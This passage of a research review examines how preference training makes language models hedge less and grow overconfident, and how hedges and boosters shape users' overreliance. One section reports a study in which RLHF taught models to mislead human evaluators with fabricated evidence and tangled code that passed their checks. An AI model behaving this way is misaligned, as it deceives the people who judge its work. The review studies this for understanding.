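Scores from AI judges can create the same link. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces an honesty scale for AI judges that runs from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, and "I don't know" gets 3. Hedging therefore raises a wrong answer's score, as developers should want. But many answers that express doubt still get low or middling scores, and a reward model trained on those scores could learn to penalize doubt itself.

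If hedges mattered only as a clue to quality, they should matter less to a scorer with better evidence. When given a reference answer, people largely ignored EMBER's hedges, but most of the AI judges still marked hedged answers down. Fein and colleagues' reward models also penalised hedges on questions they could answer. These scorers seem to have learned to penalise hedges in general, even when they don't need them as a clue. However, some of EMBER's hedges resemble refusals, and a strict judge might reject them for that reason.

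The penalty could also come from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. Reward models usually start out as language models, and Christian and colleagues found that they keep some of the original model's leanings. The study compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced such differences to the pretrained language models.

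That evidence is about values, but the three Skywork models, which share a training procedure, allow a rough check for hedging. When the right answer was hedged, the model built on Llama lost 27.1 points and the two built on Qwen lost 23.1 and 30.6. The starting model may therefore affect the size of the penalty, but the penalty was large in all three. A penalty inherited from the starting model need not come from pretraining. The Allen Institute's reward model, for example, started from a version of Llama that had already been post-trained and could have acquired a bias against hedging from earlier preference data.

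A cleaner test would be to add hedges at random to good and bad answers alike, then train several reward models on the same comparisons. If the reward models still penalized hedging, the penalty could not come from a link between hedges and poor answers in those comparisons. Repeating the test with different starting models would show how much of the penalty was inherited from them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and found that they favoured vague statements more than people did. A vague answer avoids error by claiming little, whereas a hedged answer makes a specific claim and marks it as uncertain. Training on rewards that penalize hedging but favour vagueness could therefore remove open expressions of doubt while leaving answers just as noncommittal.

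## What preference training does to a model's confidence

Reward models and AI judges give hedged answers lower scores, so a model trained on those scores should hedge less. But the penalty applies to wording, and doesn't necessarily change the model's internal probabilities or the percentage it states when asked how sure it is.

Most tests compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the developer's released chat version. The chat version has usually also gone through imitation of example answers, preference training and, increasingly, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The comparison therefore shows the overall effect of post-training, but not which step caused it.

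### Token probability

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after RLHF is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training harms calibration even when it raises accuracy.

The same thing happens in newer open models, whose developers release both the base and post-trained versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six such pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The study measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A to D. It ran each post-trained model twice, once with a bare prompt like the base model's and once in the chat format, which marks the text as a user's message and an assistant's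 reply.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74%, 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68%, 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49%, 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73%, 74% |

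On average, post-training raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format added another 0.03. The Brier score also got worse for all six models because the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. The larger model in each family did better after post-training than the smaller one, perhaps partly because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident.

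*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports the same pattern in three other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models. Confidence rose consistently, accuracy changed little and calibration got worse. A model's explanations for its answers also became more alike across repeated attempts.

Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. On an open question, a model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, confidence is 70%.

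They ran more than 650 such tests on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. But when post-trained models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but too many of the 50 attempts produced a different one.

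### Why base models start out calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. In pretraining, the model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for the other 40. The table gives the average loss for three ways of dividing the probability between A and B. The last column gives the average score if the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and picks its answers with those probabilities.

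| Probability of A | Probability of B | Average pretraining loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite | 0.60 |

If answer A is right for 60% of a set of questions, pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibration. In preference training, the reward is highest when the model always answers A, which means giving it a probability of 100% even though it is right only 60% of the time. The penalty for drift reduces this overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. At β = 0.1, full optimisation would raise the probability of A from 60% to about 92%.

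The theory holds in practice only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, roughly how its answers will be distributed. This is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a long calculation, which may be why base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics. The theory also covers training a model to imitate example answers, because that stage uses the same loss as pretraining.

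Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and that second version after preference training with DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Because the last two versions differ only by the preference step, this is much better evidence that preference training harms calibration than a comparison of a base model with a finished product. But the test covered only one small model from 2023, and the preference step combines a training method with a set of preferences, either of which could have caused the miscalibration.

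### Verbalised confidence

Even if preference training distorts a model's token probabilities, its stated confidence might still be usable. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, an early paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This finding became a common reason to ask a model how sure it is.

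The stated figures were better only by comparison, and later work found them too high as well. Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggested that models may be imitating the way people talk about certainty. The prompt can also affect which of the two measures does better, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiment.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran three further tests on their own six pairs of models. They showed each model a question with one of the four options given as the answer, asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and repeated this for every option. The figures are averages over the six models.

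| How the model expressed confidence | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Choice from seven levels, "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made calibration worse for every model on all three measures. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but this test is much harsher because it covers all four answer options, three of which are wrong. A model that gave every option 100% would have an error of 0.75, and the small Gemma model's error was 0.71. A model that states its confidence only in its chosen answer will look much better calibrated, because that answer is often right.

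The base models' stated percentages were already poor, with an average error of 0.39. Post-training made them worse, and it also damaged token probabilities that had been good. The base models' poor stated percentages make sense if stated confidence mostly reflects the numbers people write in such sentences. Pretraining directly trains a model to put the right probability on the next word, but it does little to connect the phrase "I am 80% sure" with being right 80% of the time.

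Part of the problem may lie in how models turn probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the output of an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to describe it by choosing from fixed lists, such as "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The models mostly made the same choice each time they saw the same numbers, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, so a stronger word could go with a lower probability. The models did even worse when describing how uncertain a forecast was.

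Models could still pick the wrong word for a number when they were given the exact figure and had nothing to work out. "Miscalibrated" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the score measures order and penalises a model for leaving words on the list unused. Of the nine models, six were small open ones and one was a reduced version of a commercial model.

### Hedges and boosters

Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of models at different stages of training, all from 2023 or earlier. They used three kinds of model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one that had gone through RLHF. They also used base models and finished chat models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. All the models answered multiple-choice questions, and most of the prompts asked them to express how certain they were.

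The base models and the model trained on example answers produced more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF models did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the preference for boosters arises during RLHF.

Plain statements did best with both the raters and the reward model in the same study, so this may look odd. But the prompts asked for an expression of certainty, which made a plain statement a poor reply, and boosters still scored well above hedges. Training on similar scores would make boosters more common relative to hedges, even if nobody liked them much. The match is only suggestive, since the reward model did not come from OpenAI or Meta.

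Users rarely ask an assistant how certain it is. Without such a request, no more than about 5% of the answers in Zhou and colleagues' study contained a hedge or a booster (a phrase that signals confidence), and the rest were plain statements.

That still seems to be true. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without mentioning confidence. Each question had a clear version and one that omitted its subject. For instance, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

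The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers contained a booster, so the typical error was a plain statement. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. The wording therefore carried some information about correctness, but it scored only 0.56 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

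The incomplete questions are more informative, since any answer to them involves a guess about what the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. The models hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often than wrong answers to clear questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned an assumption or the missing information.

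Some of this may come from the set-up. Sadi and colleagues asked for accurate and concise answers, and dropping "I think" is an obvious way to be concise. They also put "likely" and "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, so some answers that counted as unhedged contained a mild hedge. They tested no base models, so their results show how finished models write but not what made them write that way.

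### Confidence in recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Findeis and colleagues compared ten later models with GPT-4o, and their comparison is the closest thing to a time series for the leading commercial models. The table gives the strength scores from both AI annotators. A positive score means the model shows more of the trait than GPT-4o does.

| Model | More confident: Gemini 2.5 Flash | More confident: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Admits more uncertainty: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admits more uncertainty: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
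|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.13 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
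| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

For the GPT models, the annotators disagree even about the direction. Findeis and colleagues warn that a difference between families on a single trait may reflect the annotator. In their comparison of Gemini with GPT models, changing the annotator shifted the result for confidence by 0.39, the second-largest shift among the 40 traits.

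The disagreement could come from annotators favouring their own model family, but it may also come from length. GPT-5.1-Chat writes far shorter answers than GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Pro writes far longer ones. The Claude annotator also marked GPT-5.1-Chat as much more likely to give conclusions without full reasoning. Perhaps one annotator rates a bare verdict as confident and the other a detailed explanation. Both readings are reasonable, which is a problem for any study that treats "sounds confident" as a single trait.

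Two findings held when the annotator changed. The two later Claude models scored higher for confidence than the two earlier ones, and the Gemini models sounded more confident than GPT-4o and expressed less uncertainty. Neither finding proves overconfidence, because the comparison did not measure calibration. Both annotators also rated the later Claude models as more factually correct than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least part of the added confidence could be justified. The developers haven't disclosed enough about their training to connect the scores with preference data.

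### Wrong answers that convince more people

Preference training can also make a wrong answer more convincing without adding any boosters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after its training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems for which the model wrote a program. Both tasks have known solutions, so Wen and colleagues could compare what people approved with what was right.

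They took two models with about 7 billion parameters, already trained on example answers, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on three different rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and another from general votes on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

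The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | QuALITY, reward from judgements of the same task | QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | APPS, reward from two simple tests |
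|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed after training, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than chance.

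Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' extra mistakes either. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

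Before training, the QuALITY model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, and some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Evaluators also reported 100% confidence in more wrong answers on this task after training.

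The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to testing them. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program fooled its evaluator but passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the starting model's program looked worse but passed 58.3%.

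Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors convincing.

The models are small and old by current standards, and the APPS result isn't about human preference data. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to ordinary preference training, and its effect was almost as large (23.5 points).

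### Grading that rewards guesses

Other things besides human preferences could produce an overconfident assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as school exams do. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, and a developer who wants high scores will train a model that always answers.

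A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 60%, a guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better reply.

The argument explains why models answer when they shouldn't, but it explains less well why they leave out hedges. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right gives "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" the same score, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the hedge. For hedges to disappear, something else has to count against them, such as an AI judge that rejects hedged answers or a rater who finds them weak.

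Preferences and grading may also work together. Chatbot Arena's voters rarely chose the answer that refused more, so in effect they too scored "I don't know" close to zero. Sadi and colleagues' models answered two thirds of the incomplete questions and seldom marked the answer as a guess, which fits either explanation.

### Training on correctness alone

The 60-and-40 example suggests that any training that maximises a reward can inflate token probabilities, even if the reward is only for correct answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Training the model to imitate the right answers left it well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made its calibration worse.

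The DPO pairs were based on correctness rather than human taste, with the correct answer preferred over a randomly chosen wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty reply. So DPO can produce overconfidence even when every preference in the data is for the correct answer. The empty replies may have made this worse, because they trained the model to prefer any answer to none, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

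*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked open models from the base model through training on example answers, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The probabilities for the first token became more concentrated at every stage, including training on example answers, after which Nakkiran and colleagues still found fairly good calibration. The two results are compatible because concentrated probabilities are overconfident only if accuracy doesn't rise to match them.

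A developer that trains a model on problems with checkable answers could remove every bias against hedging from its preference data and still end up with a model whose token probabilities are too high.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format is another possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, with the answer in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the seven-level scale. The effect also appeared on questions about school mathematics and common misconceptions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where it was 8 to 22 points.

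As a result, a model's confidence in four answer options can add up to far more than 100%, even though only one can be right. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in whatever the user proposed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer as likely to be right because they appear to have given it. The researchers had inserted the answers themselves, including three wrong ones for every question, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence. The prompts for stated confidence also differed slightly, since one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", which may account for some of the gap.

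It isn't clear that preference training causes this. The experiment covered only post-trained models, and a model could learn to treat an assistant's replies as reliable from example answers alone, because the replies in training conversations are mostly correct. But the effect is relevant to any study that asks a model to rate an answer it has just given, which is the usual way to collect verbalised confidence.

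### Which experiments isolate preference data

The studies differ in how much they can say about preference data in particular:

| Experiment | What differs between the models |
|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues; Proskurina and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues on LLaMA-2 | All of post-training |
| Zhou and colleagues on GPT-3 | RLHF, along with anything else that OpenAI changed between versions |
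| Nakkiran and colleagues on Mistral 7B | The DPO step, including both its method and its data |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | The training method, with the same data and no human preferences |
| Wen and colleagues | The reward, including a version based on true correctness |

The narrower experiments point to the training method more than to human preferences as the cause of poorer calibration in token probabilities. A DPO step harmed calibration in Mistral 7B, but DPO also harmed it in Qwen3-4B when the training used only right and wrong answers. Human preferences might add to the harm, but these studies didn't measure by how much.

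The evidence suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, makes a model's errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in every condition, and wrong answers became much more persuasive when the reward came from people's judgements or an imitation of them than when it was based on whether the answer was correct.

The evidence on wording is the weakest of the three, although wording is what users see. A preference for unhedged answers is an obvious explanation for the shift from hedges to boosters, and the reward models' scores support it. But of these experiments, only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from the earlier training on example answers, and it used two models that OpenAI released in 2022.

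## What confident and hedged answers do to the people who rely on them

Users see a model's wording but not its token probabilities, so wording can change which answers they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. Users can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a right answer or checking it needlessly. A useful hedge reduces overreliance without adding much of this opposite mistake.

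### A trivia game with confident errors

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance with a game in which an AI agent answered hard questions about capital cities. Players could rely on the agent's answer or say they would look it up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", without the city. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after a booster (a phrase expressing confidence) and only about 10% of the time after a hedge. They relied on it as often after plain openings as after boosters, so they apparently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. This matters because Sadi and colleagues found that most wrong answers have no hedge.

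Three more versions, with 25 new players each, ran for 50 rounds. Players now saw the whole answer and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. Relying on an answer therefore gained points on average whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players could score well only by using the wording to tell which ones to trust.

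| How Marvin used hedges and boosters | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters on right answers, hedges on wrong ones | 97% over all 50 rounds | |
| The same, but with boosters on five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| The same, but with hedges on five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

About two thirds of the boosted answers in those rounds were right, so relying on all of them was still worthwhile, and the 76% doesn't mean that players were gullible. A player who relied on every boosted answer and no hedged answers would have made good decisions about 75% of the time.

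In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's wording perfectly indicated whether an answer was right. Players who had earlier seen right answers with hedges recovered completely, but those who had seen confident errors did not. The second group also relied on hedged answers slightly more often than people who had not seen confident errors (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The five confident errors seem to have made Marvin's hedges less useful too.

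The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some players whom the errors had confused. Players also had the advantage of finding out immediately whether Marvin was right.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge an answer from the model's explanation. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own token probabilities, which participants never saw.

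The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People reading the normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Their estimates were also less well calibrated, and mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected an assistant's usual accuracy would look overconfident on such a set. But that expectation doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

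A second experiment varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). People's estimates rose with each step in stated confidence. They also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

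Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with the normal explanations. This is a simulation, because no participant used an assistant that consistently worded its answers this way. People who did might learn to trust its hedges more, or start to ignore them.

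Participants depended heavily on the models. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When their answers differed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who know so little about a subject have to rely on cues such as tone and length.

An AI reply can persuade people without boosters such as "undoubtedly". In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI reply. The replies had few or many supporting details, and a hedged, neutral or boosted tone. Detailed replies in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Boosted replies also moved beliefs towards the AI's position, but led fewer people to change sides. The neutral replies were what this report calls plain statements, so an assistant that stopped using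 boosters could remain just as persuasive.

Hedges sometimes obscured what the AI meant. In 19% of all cases, people's beliefs moved away from the AI's position, and this was more likely when the reply was hedged. The share fell to 12% when Wu and colleagues measured movement relative to the position people thought the AI held, so misreading explains some of these shifts. The AI was always right on factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether hedges protect people from errors.

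### Hedges in different languages

A hedge works only if the reader takes it as a sign of doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gave bilingual participants a version of the trivia game in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the opening of each reply, as in Zhou and colleagues' first version.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
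|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on answers with a booster | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with a booster that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The second row comes from a separate test in which GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions and had to express its certainty. Rathi and colleagues call the product "overreliance risk", the chance that someone accepts a wrong answer when the model uses a booster.

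GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, in line with how Japanese speakers tend to write. These speakers also relied on answers that opened with a hedge more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not make the answers safer. If polite writers routinely say "I think", readers have less reason to treat the phrase as a warning. A developer who tuned an assistant's hedges on English speakers could therefore misjudge how speakers of other languages will respond to them.

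The product leaves out how often a model uses boosters, so it isn't the risk across all answers. GPT-4o boosted 42% of its English answers and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. On these figures, boosted errors that people accept would make up about 3% of English answers and up to 5% of Japanese ones. The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to accept right and wrong answers, which is plausible for questions this obscure.

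### Hedges that miss their target

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied first-person hedges like the one in their title. According to Wu and colleagues, these hedges helped reduce overreliance on incorrect answers. But a hedge can also put people off a correct answer. How much this matters depends on which answers are hedged.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person who can see a target pattern describes a piece, and an AI picks one from 24 that look alike and reports what it did. The person can't see the AI's board, so a description like "the pink piece" can easily lead the AI to the wrong one. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move or step in. Only 36% of the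 moves were right.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the AI's messages. In the last two columns of the table, a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. The final column is a projection for an AI that is right 80% of the time, and assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong moves would stay the same.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions, 36% of moves right | Good decisions, 80% of moves right |
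|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% | 43% | 68% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% | 72% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% | 66% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

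Poelitz and colleagues knew which moves were wrong, so in the third version they could hedge about half of the errors and none of the right moves. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged errors, compared with 59% of the same moves without a hedge. Their acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A real assistant isn't told which of its answers are wrong, so in the fourth version the hedge appeared when the AI's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have done almost as well.

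These hedges did harm. People accepted the 13 correct moves marked with a hedge 49% of the time, down from 87%. Their acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. They accepted unhedged errors slightly more often (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because the lack of a warning reassured them. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the figures for the 13 correct moves are descriptive and people were judging recordings rather than playing.

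The projection suggests that false alarms do more harm as assistants improve. With an AI that is right 36% of the time, people do about as well with badly placed hedges as with the description alone. With one that is right 80% of the time, badly placed hedges cut good decisions from 71% to 58%, because most of the answers people reject are correct. Even the exact hedges help almost not at all at 80%, because there are few errors to catch. They could still be worth having in medicine, where accepting an error can do far more harm than checking a correct answer.

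### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

People might learn to discount an assistant's confidence if it misleads them often enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

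In the third and strictest experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the participant had given. Participants were, on average, 95% sure of that answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Other participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer at the end.

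| Advice, and record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to resist the bad assistant. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. But feedback also had a drawback, because two thirds of those who had seen the assistant get four questions right gave up their own correct answer when it was then wrong. An assistant that is usually right may therefore be especially persuasive when it makes a mistake.

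In the second experiment, people without feedback still reported that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one. Yet on the last question, which they had been unsure about, the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89% of them, respectively. Noticing that an assistant is somewhat unreliable doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from following its advice.

Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so the immediate feedback in Zhou and colleagues' game seems important. Their players could learn which boosters to trust, but someone who asks a chat assistant about history, or about a career decision whose results will take years to appear, usually can't.

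In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones, so GPT-5's advantage may reflect length and fluency as much as any special trust in AI.

None of the four experiments varied hedges or boosters. The persuasion rates are probably higher than in normal use, because ordinary assistants don't have instructions to persuade people of false answers. The finding about feedback should carry over better, since it comes from comparing assistants with the same instructions to persuade.

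### Novices and an assistant that agrees with them

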